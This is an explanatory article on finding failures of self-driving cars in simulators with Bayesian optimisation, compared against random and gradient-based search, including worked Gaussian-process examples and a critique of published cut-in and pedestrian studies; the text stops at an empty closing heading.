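# Bayesian optimisation for finding failures of self-driving cars, compared with gradient-based search

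## Searching a simulator for failures of a driving system

Before a company puts a self-driving car on the road, its engineers want to know in which traffic situations the car would crash, leave its lane or otherwise fail. Engineers do much of this testing in simulators, programs that compute how a virtual car and the traffic around it move while the real driving software controls the car. That software, called the system under test, may be a single speed controller or a full stack that processes camera images, predicts what other drivers will do and plans a path.

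A simulator can stage far more situations than anyone has time to run, so an algorithm often chooses which to run next. Bayesian optimisation chooses using a statistical model of past results, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested situation. Gradient-based search instead uses derivatives of the driving software, the vehicle's motion or both to find which change to a situation would make it more dangerous.

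### Why road miles fall short

The obvious way to test a car is to drive it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report of 2016, worked out how far. People in the United States die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a car's chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is F, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs so many clean miles that a car with rate F would manage them with a probability of only 1 − C. Solving for n gives

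n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the optimistic case, since it assumes no deaths. If the fleet were about as safe as human drivers, measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

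Fleets have grown a lot since then. Waymo, the robotaxi company, counted 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. In September, Loupia (2026) reported a newer total of 271 million miles in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is enough to support claims about injuries, as Kalra and Paddock expected, since they thought a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes. But at the national rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would result in about three deaths, too few to measure a death rate precisely. The miles also come from a limited kind of driving, on what Quartz (2026) described as pre-mapped urban roads. And because they were driven after release, they don't help a developer who has just rewritten the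 planner decide whether the new version is ready for release.

In a simulator, engineers can make a pedestrian step out two metres ahead of the car a thousand times without hurting anyone. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, noted that the same robotaxi company had by then reported more than 15 billion simulated miles. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already permits some simulated tests when a manufacturer seeks approval for a variant, according to Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*.

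Crashes would be rare in a simulation of ordinary traffic, as they are on real roads. Scenario-based testing instead simulates many variations of one kind of difficult situation.

### One test, from scenario parameters to a safety margin

In a cut-in scenario, for example, the tested car is driving along a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a slower car in the next lane moves over in front of it.

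Whether this test is fair depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. If a developer limits a system to dry motorways in daylight, a failure in snow counts for little. Within that domain, Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels of description. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a slower car cuts in on a motorway". A logical scenario gives ranges instead, such as a speed of 15 to 30 m/s for the other car and a gap of 5 to 50 metres when it enters the lane. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range, such as 20 m/s and 20 metres, and only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator. The numbers that define it are the scenario parameters. This example has two, but others could describe the road surface, the weather or the other car's steering. Specifying the steering at every tenth of a second is enough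 to increase the number of parameters from a handful to dozens or hundreds.

Once the run starts, the simulator gives the software an observation, such as a camera image or the other car's position and speed. The software outputs steering and braking commands. A model of vehicle motion then computes the tested car's position a moment later, which changes the next observation. Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open-loop test, the software receives a fixed recording, so its commands don't affect later observations. Even if it brakes much too late, the next frame still comes from a drive in which the driver braked in time.

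After the run, a formula summarises what happened as one number, the safety margin. More dangerous outcomes have lower margins, and a margin of zero or below counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest distance between the two vehicles as a common choice of margin for collisions.

The cut-in is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the software takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The cars are closing at 10 m/s, so the tested car loses 5 metres of gap before the brakes act and another 10 metres (10² divided by 2 × 5) before the speeds match. Of the original 20 metres, 5 remain, and the car passes with a margin of 5. Had the gap been 12 metres, the car would have been 3 metres short of the room it needed. In general, for a gap g, closing speed v, reaction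 time t and braking a,

margin = g − v·t − v² / (2a).

No formula gives the margin for a real driving stack, which is why testers use a simulator. The margin is still a function of the scenario parameters, and a search for failures looks for parameter values where it is low. A graded score guides this search in a way that a pass or fail result cannot, because a pass with 5 metres to spare suggests that failures are more likely to be nearby than a pass with 40 metres to spare does.

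The choice of score also limits which failures a search can find. Awasthi and colleagues tested a motion planner on a car approaching a slower one on a two-lane highway, varying both cars' speeds and the starting gap. A hard constraint inside the planner ruled out collisions, so they scored each run by how far the car strayed sideways, with failure at 3.5 metres, the width of a lane. But the planner could also fail by finding no valid plan. The car doesn't move in such a run, so its sideways score stays at the starting value of 1.75 metres, which counts as safe, and they needed a second score to detect the failure.

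### Gradients, and how much of the software a tester can use

A derivative measures how fast an output changes as one input changes, and a gradient collects the derivatives for all the inputs. In the cut-in example, one more metre of gap adds one metre of margin. One more metre per second of closing speed reduces the margin by t + v/a, which is 2.5 metres at the values above. The gradient with respect to gap and closing speed is therefore (1, −2.5), so the search can reduce the margin by shrinking the gap and by slowing the other car down, which raises the closing speed. Gradient descent repeats such steps, recomputing the gradient each time.

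Backpropagation is the standard way to compute a neural network's gradient. A network is a chain of simple operations, each with a known derivative. Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards, multiplying these derivatives by the chain rule. One backward pass gives the derivative of a single output with respect to every input and every weight, and it takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network once, however many inputs there are. Developers use the derivatives for the weights to train the network, while a tester keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives for the input, for example to find which shift in the other car's position would make the network brake less.

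In a closed-loop simulation, the other car's position affects what the tested car observes, which affects its braking, which affects where it is a moment later, and this repeats until the run ends. An exact gradient of the margin requires a derivative for every step in this chain, and many simulators don't provide derivatives for the steps they compute. A tester can instead estimate the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the simulation, but this takes d extra runs for d parameters.

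Which search methods are possible depends on how much access the tester has to the system's internals. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about, and a white box if it can be described analytically or in a formal language. Grey boxes lie in between. A black-box search uses only the scenario parameters it puts in and the results it gets out. Bayesian optimisation works this way, so it can test software even if the supplier does not disclose the internals.

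Whether a neural network counts as a black box depends on the definition. By Corso and colleagues' definition, a network with millions of weights is a black box even to the company that trained it, because methods for proving properties of networks do not scale to that size. The company can still backpropagate through the network. Gradient-based search needs this kind of access, which is more than inputs and results but much less than a formal model that would support a proof.

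### Finding a failure, mapping failures, estimating how often they happen

People search simulators for failures with three different aims. The least demanding, known as falsification, is to find one failure. That is enough to show that the software has a fault, and engineers can start on a repair. A common variation is to look for the most likely failure, because a crash that needs a freak combination of events matters less. A more demanding aim is to map all the regions of the parameter space in which the system fails. The third is to estimate how often failures would occur in use. This requires a probability for each combination of parameters, because the failure rate is the total probability of all the combinations that end in failure.

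The highway test by Awasthi and colleagues shows the difference between falsification, mapping failures and estimating a failure rate. They ran every combination of 11 values for each of the three parameters, 1,331 simulations in all, and found two separate clusters of failures, one of 56 runs and one of 52. Finding any one of those 108 failures is enough for falsification, but a map must include both clusters and their edges. The 8% of runs that failed is not the failure rate in real driving, because the grid weights every combination equally and real drivers come up behind a stationary car at 25 m/s less often than they follow a moving one.

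A method that does well at one of these jobs can do badly at another. Falsification methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that even a long list of failures may not cover the operational domain.

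### The baseline: random sampling

The simplest search draws each test at random from the parameter ranges and takes no notice of earlier results. Any cleverer method has to beat it, and its performance is easy to work out. Let p be the fraction of tests that fail, and E the average number of runs up to and including the first failure. The first run always has to happen. With probability 1 − p it passes, and the search is back where it started, so

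E = 1 + (1 − p)·E, which gives E = 1/p.

If 4% of tests fail, random sampling needs 25 runs on average. If 0.01% fail, it needs 10,000, which at a minute per simulation keeps one computer busy for a week. Luck varies a good deal around these averages. At 4%, about one search in three will still have found nothing after 25 runs, and a 95% chance of success takes 74. (The formula for that last figure is the one Kalra and Paddock applied to miles, with tests in place of miles.)

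Each of the two failure types in the three-parameter highway test makes up about 4% of the grid. Random sampling would therefore take roughly 25 runs on average to find a given type, and about 37 to find both.

Many studies instead compare their search with a full grid, which is much easier to beat than random sampling. The size of a grid multiplies with every parameter. Testing 11 values for each of three parameters takes 1,331 runs, and for each of six it takes 1,771,561. Random sampling needs about 1/p runs to find a failure, where p is the fraction of tests that fail, and this does not depend directly on the number of parameters. When Awasthi and colleagues went from three parameters to six, adding the car's sideways starting position, wind and road friction, they thinned the grid to 19,800 runs to keep it feasible. Of these, 6,174 showed one type of failure and 720 the other. Random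 sampling from that grid would find the common type in about 3 runs and the rarer one in about 28. A search that needed 100 runs to find the rarer type would use 198 times fewer simulations than the grid but would still be slower than random sampling. The comparison with the grid is misleading partly because the grid's total includes all the runs it makes after the first failure to map the rest of the space.

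Random sampling becomes less effective at finding failures as the driving software improves. Corso and colleagues note that validation often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare, and that random search may then become intractable. A better search method can help at that stage, and there are several besides Bayesian optimisation and gradient-based search. Evolutionary search keeps the most dangerous tests found so far and alters or recombines them to make new ones. Reinforcement learning trains the surrounding traffic, by trial and error, to provoke failures. Generative models learn from recorded traffic what realistic driving looks like, and a tester then steers them towards dangerous examples.

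In their 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues report that all three are in current use and that the same difficulty affects the whole field. A search that strongly favours dangerous situations tends to produce ones that would never happen on a road, but restricting it too tightly to normal traffic can make it miss real failures.

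## The case for Bayesian optimisation and how it works

Random sampling chooses each run without using the results of earlier ones. If three cut-ins with long gaps all ended with plenty of room to spare, a fourth with a similar gap probably will too, so the tester would learn very little from running it. Bayesian optimisation (BO) uses its statistical model to make this kind of judgement by calculation.

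Much of the case for BO is that it doesn't need access to a system's internals. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* that for many industrial systems, engineers have no explicit mathematical model and can only run simulations. Methods that need derivatives of the system are then unusable, but a black-box search such as BO still works. The same search code can test a ten-line speed controller or a neural network. Corso and colleagues add that the simulator's internal state may also be unavailable, for technical or privacy reasons, and BO doesn't need that either.

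BO is also designed to use more of the information from each simulation. Ramezani and colleagues divide black-box optimisers into direct-search methods, which use only the measured margins, and model-based methods such as BO, which also build a model of how the margin depends on the parameters. The model takes extra computing, which is worthwhile when each simulation is slow. In *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) criticise simulated annealing and evolution strategies for making no use of earlier simulations. This is a bit unfair to evolutionary search, which keeps its most dangerous tests and builds on them. However, evolutionary search does discard most of the safe results, which BO uses to estimate where failures are unlikely.

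The model covers the whole parameter range, and BO takes its uncertainty into account when choosing the next test. Because uncertainty is high in untested regions, BO can test a 10-metre gap and then jump to a 45-metre one. A search that only moves downhill from its starting point stops at the nearest low point, and the margin of a complex driving system usually has many of these.

Even so, BO has received little attention in falsification, according to Ramezani and colleagues. They suggest this is because the standard version learns very little when the margin is constant over large regions or jumps suddenly. They instead fitted the model only within a small region around the best result so far, and moved or resized that region as the search went on. This beat traditional optimisers on the benchmark problems that were hardest to falsify. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical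 Systems* (2026) describes a newer black-box alternative, in which a language model reads past inputs and their scores and proposes the next input. This method often did better than specialised falsification tools.

### From seed tests to the next simulation

A BO search begins with a few seed tests, since the model can't predict much without data. Awasthi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of two to five seed tests per parameter. They used five, so their three-parameter highway scenario needed 15 runs and the six-parameter version needed 30. To spread the tests out, they used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice. With 15 tests and a speed range of 5 to 25 m/s, each slice is 1.33 m/s wide.

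The search then fits a Gaussian process (GP) to the results. A GP treats the unknown margins at all parameter values as random quantities, any finite number of which have a joint normal distribution. The tester has to supply two things. One is the prior mean m, the margin to expect before seeing any results. The other is the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the margins at two settings x and x′, and so determines how much a result at one setting changes the prediction at the other. Awasthi and colleagues used the squared-exponential kernel:

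k(x, x′) = s_f² · exp( −½ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ² )

Here s_f is the signal standard deviation, which is how far margins typically are from the prior mean. Each parameter i has a length-scale ℓᵢ, the distance over which results stay informative. The margins of two tests have a correlation of 0.61 if the tests are one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. If wind barely affects the outcome, its length-scale will be long, and a test at one wind speed will be very informative about all the others.

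Testers seldom know the length-scales in advance. BO software therefore usually chooses the values that would have made the observed results most probable, by maximising

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀK⁻¹(y − m) − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π

where y is the list of n results and K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the tests. The first term favours settings under which the results are unsurprising. The second works against settings so flexible that almost any results would have fitted. With only a handful of seed tests, the estimate can be a long way off.

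Once the kernel is fixed, the prediction at an untested setting x is a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance s²(x):

μ(x) = m + kᵀK⁻¹(y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

In these formulas, k without arguments is the list of kernel values between x and each past test. The predicted mean is the prior mean plus a weighted sum of the differences between past results and the prior mean. The variance starts at s_f² and shrinks near past tests. It depends on where those tests were but not on their results. If repeating a test can give a different margin, the tester adds the variance of this noise to the diagonal of K.

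The acquisition function then uses these two numbers to choose the next test. Several acquisition functions are in common use, and they differ in how they trade off a low predicted margin against high uncertainty. Below, y* denotes the lowest margin found so far, and Φ and φ denote the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution.

The *lower confidence bound* is a pessimistic guess at the margin,

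LCB(x) = μ(x) − κ·s(x),

and the search tests the setting where it is lowest. A larger multiplier κ sends the search to less-explored regions.

The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a test will produce a new lowest margin,

PI(x) = Φ(z), with z = (y* − μ(x)) / s(x).

It goes back to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s and ignores the size of the improvement. *Expected improvement*, which Jonas Močkus and colleagues proposed in 1978, averages over the size as well:

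EI(x) = (y* − μ(x))·Φ(z) + s(x)·φ(z).

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes it as the more satisfying of the two for that reason. *Thompson sampling* instead draws one possible version of the true function at random from the GP and tests the setting where that function is lowest. The draws vary a lot where the uncertainty is large, so the search visits those regions some of the time, with no need for a multiplier.

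Finding the best point of an acquisition function is itself an optimisation problem, but it takes little compute because it involves only the formulas above and no simulation. BO software often solves it by gradient descent from many random starting points. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes that the acquisition function is much easier to differentiate than the objective it stands in for. The gradients BO uses are those of its own statistical model, so they require nothing from the driving software.

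The simulator then runs the chosen test, the search adds the result to the data and refits the GP, and the loop repeats. In falsification, the search can stop at the first margin below zero. Otherwise it stops when the simulation budget runs out.

### A cut-in gap, worked through

In a simple example, another car cuts in, and the only parameter is the gap when it enters the lane, which ranges from 5 to 50 metres. The margin is the closest approach in metres. The prior mean is 8 metres, the signal standard deviation is 4 metres, the length-scale is 10 metres and there is no noise. Two seed tests gave margins of 4 metres at a gap of 15 metres and 9 metres at a gap of 35 metres.

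The tests are two length-scales apart, so their covariance is 16 × 0.135 = 2.17, and

K = [16, 2.17; 2.17, 16].

The results differ from the prior mean by −4 and +1. Multiplying these by K⁻¹ gives the weights −0.263 and 0.098. A gap of 5 metres is one length-scale from the first test and three from the second, so its kernel values are 9.70 and 0.18. The predicted margin is therefore

μ(5) = 8 + 9.70 × (−0.263) + 0.18 × 0.098 ≈ 5.46.

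The variance starts at 16, and the two tests take off 5.97. That leaves 10.03, or a standard deviation of 3.17. The same steps give the predictions at 25 and 45 metres:

| Gap | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Mean minus two deviations | Probability of a margin below 4 | Expected improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 5.46 | 3.17 | −0.87 | 32% | 0.66 m |
| 25 m | 6.40 | 2.37 | 1.65 | 16% | 0.19 m |
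| 45 m | 8.91 | 3.17 | 2.57 | 6% | 0.08 m |

The predictions for gaps of 5 and 45 metres are equally uncertain, because each gap is 10 metres beyond the nearest test. The prediction for 25 metres is less uncertain because there is a test on either side. With a multiplier of 2, the lower confidence bound is lowest at 5 metres, so the search tests that gap next. Of the three gaps, 5 metres also has the highest probability of improvement and the highest expected improvement. Thompson sampling would choose 5 metres more often than either of the others, but in many draws it would choose 25 or 45.

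Probability of improvement behaves differently if the search can pick any gap in the range. A gap of 14.9 metres has about a 54% chance of a margin below 4, because the predicted margin is slightly lower just to the left of the first test. That is higher than the 32% chance at 5 metres, but the improvement would be a few centimetres at most. Awasthi and colleagues describe the method as greedy. Requiring a minimum improvement, set by a margin parameter, reduces the problem. A tester looking for failures can also replace y* with zero, since lowering the margin from 4 to 3.9 does not produce a failure. The chance of a margin below zero is about 4% at 5 metres, under 0.4% at 25 and 45, and almost zero at 14.9. Ramezani and colleagues likewise adjusted probability of improvement to put more weight on failures.

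Suppose the test at 5 metres gives a margin of 1, a near miss. After refitting, the pessimistic guess is lowest at a gap of about 8 metres, where the predicted margin is 1.36 with a standard deviation of 0.57, so two standard deviations below the prediction is 0.22. The pessimistic guess is therefore above zero for every gap from 5 to 50 metres after three simulations, but the tester can't yet stop and declare the range free of failures.

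### Safety rules with several conditions

Ghosh and colleagues worked out when a tester may do that, including for safety rules more complicated than a single distance. Suppose a car must stay at least two metres from the vehicle ahead and also keep inside its lane. Each condition has its own margin, which is positive when the car meets the condition. The car meets both only if the smaller margin is positive, so "and" becomes a minimum. If meeting either condition is enough, only the larger margin has to be positive, so "or" becomes a maximum. A negation flips the sign. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so it is also a maximum. Their example is a quadcopter that must fly below 3 metres when its battery is under 30%. With battery level b and height h, the combined margin is max(b − 0.3, 3 − h).

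Running BO on such a rule in the obvious way, by fitting one GP to the combined margin from each simulation, can give wrong predictions because minima and maxima have kinks. For example, as the gap shrinks, the distance margin might fall smoothly until it drops below the lane margin, where the combined margin switches from one curve to the other. A GP with a squared-exponential kernel fits smooth functions, so near a kink its predictions may miss the true minimum, with the true value outside its uncertainty range.

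Ghosh and colleagues instead fit one GP to each of the underlying quantities. They write the rule as a parse tree, with the quantities as its leaves and a minimum or maximum at each branching point. For each candidate test, the search computes a lower confidence bound for every leaf and combines the bounds using the tree's minimums and maximums. For example, if the GPs predict a distance margin of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and a lane margin of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the bounds two standard deviations below the means are 1 and 0.6. The combined bound is 0.6 if the car has to meet both conditions, and 1 if either is enough. The search runs the test with the lowest combined bound. Since one simulation measures every quantity, each run updates all the GPs.

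This works because taking a minimum or maximum never reverses an ordering, so if every leaf's bound is at or below its true value, the combined bound is at or below the true combined margin.

The theorem follows from this. Each leaf gets the bound μᵢ − β^½·sᵢ, where the multiplier is

β^½ = Σᵢ Bᵢ + 4σ·√( 1 + ln(1/δ) + Σᵢ Iᵢ ).

Here Bᵢ is an upper limit on a measure of the size and roughness of quantity i, σ describes the noise, δ is the chance of error the tester will accept, and Iᵢ is the amount of information the results so far carry about quantity i. The search always picks the test with the lowest combined bound in the whole range. If that bound is above zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ no setting in the range leads to a failure. A second theorem gives a number of tests after which, with the same probability, the worst margin found is within a chosen distance ε of the worst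 that exists. If the worst margin found by then is above ε, the system passes.

The theorem would let a tester treat the software as a black box and, after a finite number of simulations, conclude with a small chance of error that it has no failures. Random sampling can support only a statement about the failure rate, even after years without a failure.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the search experimentally, but not the certificate. In a toy problem, the combined margin was max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10. Its minimum is about −0.06, at a kink where the two curves cross, and the only failures are close to that point. They ran 50 rounds of BO from five random seed tests, and repeated this 15 times. With a GP for each curve, the search converged to the minimum in about 5 rounds every time. With a single GP for the combined margin, it took more than 35 rounds, and in 5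 of the 15 repeats it never reached the minimum.

The one driving example is simple. A car starts at 3 m/s, 5 metres from an obstacle, and brakes according to a noisy sensor. The search chose the sensor's reading of the obstacle's position, between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, at each of 100 time steps, giving 100 parameters. In ten repeats with 250 simulations each, BO found more failures on average than random sampling did. The worst failure it found was also somewhat worse, averaging about 1.4 centimetres past the obstacle against 0.7 (margins of −0.0138 and −0.0067). Mapping the parameters to a lower-dimensional space before running BO gave results between those of standard BO and random sampling. Because the rule had only one condition, this experiment does not test the parse tree.

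The other two systems were standard simulated control problems from the OpenAI Gym collection, with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. One was a two-dimensional robot arm with six parameters. A run counted as safe if the arm reached its target or avoided unnecessary rotation. In all ten repeats of 200 simulations, separate GPs found more failures than a single GP, and random sampling found none in three of the repeats. The difference in the worst failure was small, averaging −0.1283 with separate GPs and −0.1212 with one.

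The other exercise, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, had five parameters and a rule that combined a maximum and a minimum. The separate GPs made the most difference here. For one of two controllers, the worst failure averaged −0.54 with separate GPs, −0.39 with a single GP and −0.04 with random sampling. The single GP found fewer failures than random sampling because its model of the combined margin was so inaccurate that the search went to the wrong places. The pattern was similar but weaker for the other controller.

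So BO with a badly specified model can do worse than a search with no model. Failure counts also need careful interpretation, because once a search of this kind has found a dangerous region, it tends to keep sampling there for worse failures. Fifty failures may all be versions of the same one, while random sampling finds fewer but spreads them over the whole range. Ghosh and colleagues didn't report how many distinct kinds of failure each method found.

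### What a certificate would depend on

All of these systems had failures, and none of the experiments produced a certificate that a system was safe. Such a certificate requires the limits Bᵢ, each of which is an upper limit on a quantity's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions that belongs to the chosen kernel. The norm increases as a function gets larger, or as it varies faster than the kernel's length-scale allows for. A function with a kink or a jump has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel.

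The cut-in example has no noise, so the second part of the multiplier is zero and the multiplier equals B. Setting it to 2 therefore assumes that the norm of the true margin, measured from the prior mean of 8, is at most 2. Nothing in the example justifies this. Any function that passes through the three results has a norm of at least 1.77, so 2 is possible but leaves little room. With a limit of 2.5, the lower bound would fall below zero near gaps of 8 and 50 metres, and the certificate would no longer hold. It also fails if the length-scale is 5 metres instead of 10 and the multiplier stays at 2, because the bound at a gap of 10 metres is then −2.62. Whether the three simulations rule out a failure therefore depends on the norm limit and length-scale that the tester assumed before the first run.

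Data alone can show that the norm is at least some value, but not that it is at most some value, because a very rough function can pass through any finite set of points while behaving quite differently between them. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to get an upper limit from the kind of knowledge engineers have. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat that this is impossible at present in a shorter paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*.

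Fiedler and colleagues studied a related problem, in which BO tunes a real machine and must never try a dangerous setting. The algorithms for both problems use confidence bounds of the same form. The researchers generated an artificial function whose norm they knew and ran a popular algorithm, SafeOpt, on it 10,000 times. With the true norm and an accepted error of 1%, no run tried an unsafe setting. But 1,338 runs did when the norm was set too low, at 2.5, and 2,862 did with a fixed multiplier of 2, a common shortcut in practice.

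A tester could choose a very high norm to be safe. In Fiedler and colleagues' problem, that can make the algorithm so conservative that it stops exploring. A search for failures can continue because the virtual car can crash any number of times. But a higher norm widens the uncertainty around every prediction, so the tester will need more simulations before the lowest bound rises above zero, possibly far more than the budget allows. It is also unclear how high the norm would need to be.

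Several researchers have tried to remove the need to know the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from the data during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm of this type. These estimates need their own assumptions, because data alone cannot put an upper bound on the norm. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) proves that a search can still converge efficiently to the optimum when both the length-scale and the norm are unknown. This result helps with finding failures, but a tester can't use it to decide when to stop and declare that there are none.

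Fiedler and colleagues suggest using a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the margin can change. Engineers can at least interpret it and sometimes derive it from physics. If one metre of gap changes the margin by at most one metre, a test with a margin of 9 at 35 metres rules out failures at all gaps between 26 and 44. The test at 15 metres covers 11 to 19, and the near miss at 5 covers gaps up to 6. Gaps of 6 to 11, 19 to 26 and 44 to 50 metres still need testing. This method needs neither a kernel nor a norm, and without noise there is no chance of error. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* also assumes a Lipschitz-continuous score, but uses it for a weaker guarantee, a lower limit on the probability that the system meets its specification.

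Even a finite Lipschitz bound is hard to defend for a real driving stack. A planner may brake for a car at 20.0 metres and change lanes for one at 20.1. An object detector may detect a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same pedestrian when the light changes slightly. The margin can jump at such points, in which case no finite Lipschitz bound exists, and the failure may be right at the jump. Splitting a rule into separate quantities doesn't help, because each one can still jump. Even the closest approach, the simplest margin, is a minimum over time, so it can have a kink where the moment of closest approach shifts from early in the run to late.

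The theorem also assumes the kernel is fixed in advance, whereas BO software usually re-estimates the length-scales as results come in. Fiedler and colleagues note that theory for this case is only slowly emerging. A run of uneventful early tests can make the software choose a long length-scale, which lowers the estimated uncertainty everywhere, including at the edge of a narrow region of failures that no test has come near.

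Even with a correct norm and kernel, the certificate would cover only the simulator and the parameters the tester chose. If the simulation kept the road dry, a proof that no cut-in gap from 5 to 50 metres leads to a crash would not apply to wet roads. The proof might not hold on real dry roads either if the simulated tyres grip better than real ones.

A poor kernel wastes simulations, as it did for the car in the valley, but any failure BO finds is still one the simulator produced. The tester can rerun the simulation to confirm it. A certificate can't be checked this way, because the model is the only evidence for the untested settings.

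## What Bayesian optimisation has found in published driving tests

Published driving tests have used evolutionary search far more often than BO. Zhong and colleagues surveyed 32 papers on testing in realistic simulators in 2021, and found that eleven used evolutionary search and three used BO. Five of the papers tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software that handles everything from raw sensor data to steering commands, but none of them used BO. Tests using BO have mostly examined smaller systems, such as a cruise controller or a motion planner that receives the exact positions of all the other cars.

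### A cut-in, a right turn and a hidden pedestrian

The earliest of the three BO papers, from 2018, tested adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In the tests, another car cut in, and a GP modelled the probability of a collision at each combination of settings. The search aimed to map the boundary between crashes and safe passes rather than find the lowest margin. According to Zhong and colleagues, each round ran the tests with the most uncertain predictions among those where the predicted chance of a collision was close to 50%. A test deep inside the crash region would have added little information about the boundary.

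Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek (2019), in *Generating Adversarial Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*, tested a more complex system, a neural network that drove using images from a front camera. It could follow a lane, keep its distance from other cars and brake in an emergency. They tested it on an unprotected right turn in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. BO adjusted the rules that set the position and speed of another car and a pedestrian at each moment. The margin was the closest distance, the acquisition function was expected improvement, and the aim was to find a first dangerous run in as few simulations as possible. BO uses only the result of each run, so it could be applied even though the parameters affected the distance through a renderer and an image-processing network.

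Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization*, tested a low-speed automated vehicle in the commercial simulator CarMaker. In the scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars and the vehicle has to brake. The search varied four numbers: the car's speed (40 to 60 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (5 to 20 km/h), the crossing angle (0 to 10 degrees) and how hard the car brakes (3 to 6 m/s²). Braking strength is a property of the car, not the situation, so the search was partly testing different versions of the car. The margin was the distance between car and pedestrian minus 5 metres, so any pass closer than 5 metres counted as a failure and a collision scored −5. The acquisition function was again expected improvement.

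Bayesian optimisation found a collision in which the car was travelling at 58 km/h, the pedestrian was running at 17.8 km/h and the car's braking deceleration was 3 m/s². A plot of the search, with braking fixed at that value, covers 22 runs. Nobody compared the search with another method or measured what fraction of the settings fail, so it is impossible to tell whether random sampling would have needed more than 22 runs.

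The collision is also easy to predict, because the car's radar had a range of 15 metres and a car braking at 3 m/s² from 58 km/h needs 43 metres to stop. Gangopadhyay and colleagues found no failures with braking above 5 m/s², and concluded that braking this hard would be a safe strategy. That conclusion would be hard to defend from the numbers alone, because a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 23 metres to stop even at 6 m/s². If it starts braking when the pedestrian is 15 metres away, it is still travelling at about 36 km/h when it reaches the place where the pedestrian was. Whether it hits the pedestrian depends on timing, and a short search that found no collisions is weak evidence that no timing would cause one.

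### Removing a failure so that others appear

Gangopadhyay and colleagues removed the region around each failure from the search and restarted BO in the remaining space, so that it would not return to a failure it had already found.

A sine wave, sin(2πw/1600) for w between 0 and 5000, illustrates the method. It has minima at 1200, 2800 and 4400. If BO finds the one at 1200, the method then measures the width of the dip by searching up to 800 to either side for the nearest points where the function is zero. It does this by running BO on the square of the function, which is lowest where the function is zero. This gives 800 and 1600. The method removes everything between these points, searches 0 to 800 and 1600 to 5000 separately, and continues until no regions are left.

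With several parameters, the method does this along each one in turn, which gives a box around the failure. On mathematical test functions it separated many dips, including 512 for a function of ten variables, but evaluating a formula takes almost no computation. In a simulator, a four-dimensional box takes at least eight boundary searches, two for each parameter, and each search uses simulations to locate the edge of a failure the tester already knows about.

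A box is probably the wrong shape for this failure, too. In all five dangerous settings that the paper lists as examples of what the search found, the car is between 3.0 and 3.6 times as fast as the pedestrian, although the ranges allowed ratios from 2 to 12. The narrow spread makes sense because a collision requires both to reach the same place at the same moment. The five settings may well lie in a single slanted band that runs from slow car and slow pedestrian to fast car and fast pedestrian. If boxes with sides parallel to the axes were used to cover such a band, they would cut it into pieces, and each piece would be counted as a new failure.

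### Painted lines and maps of the boundary

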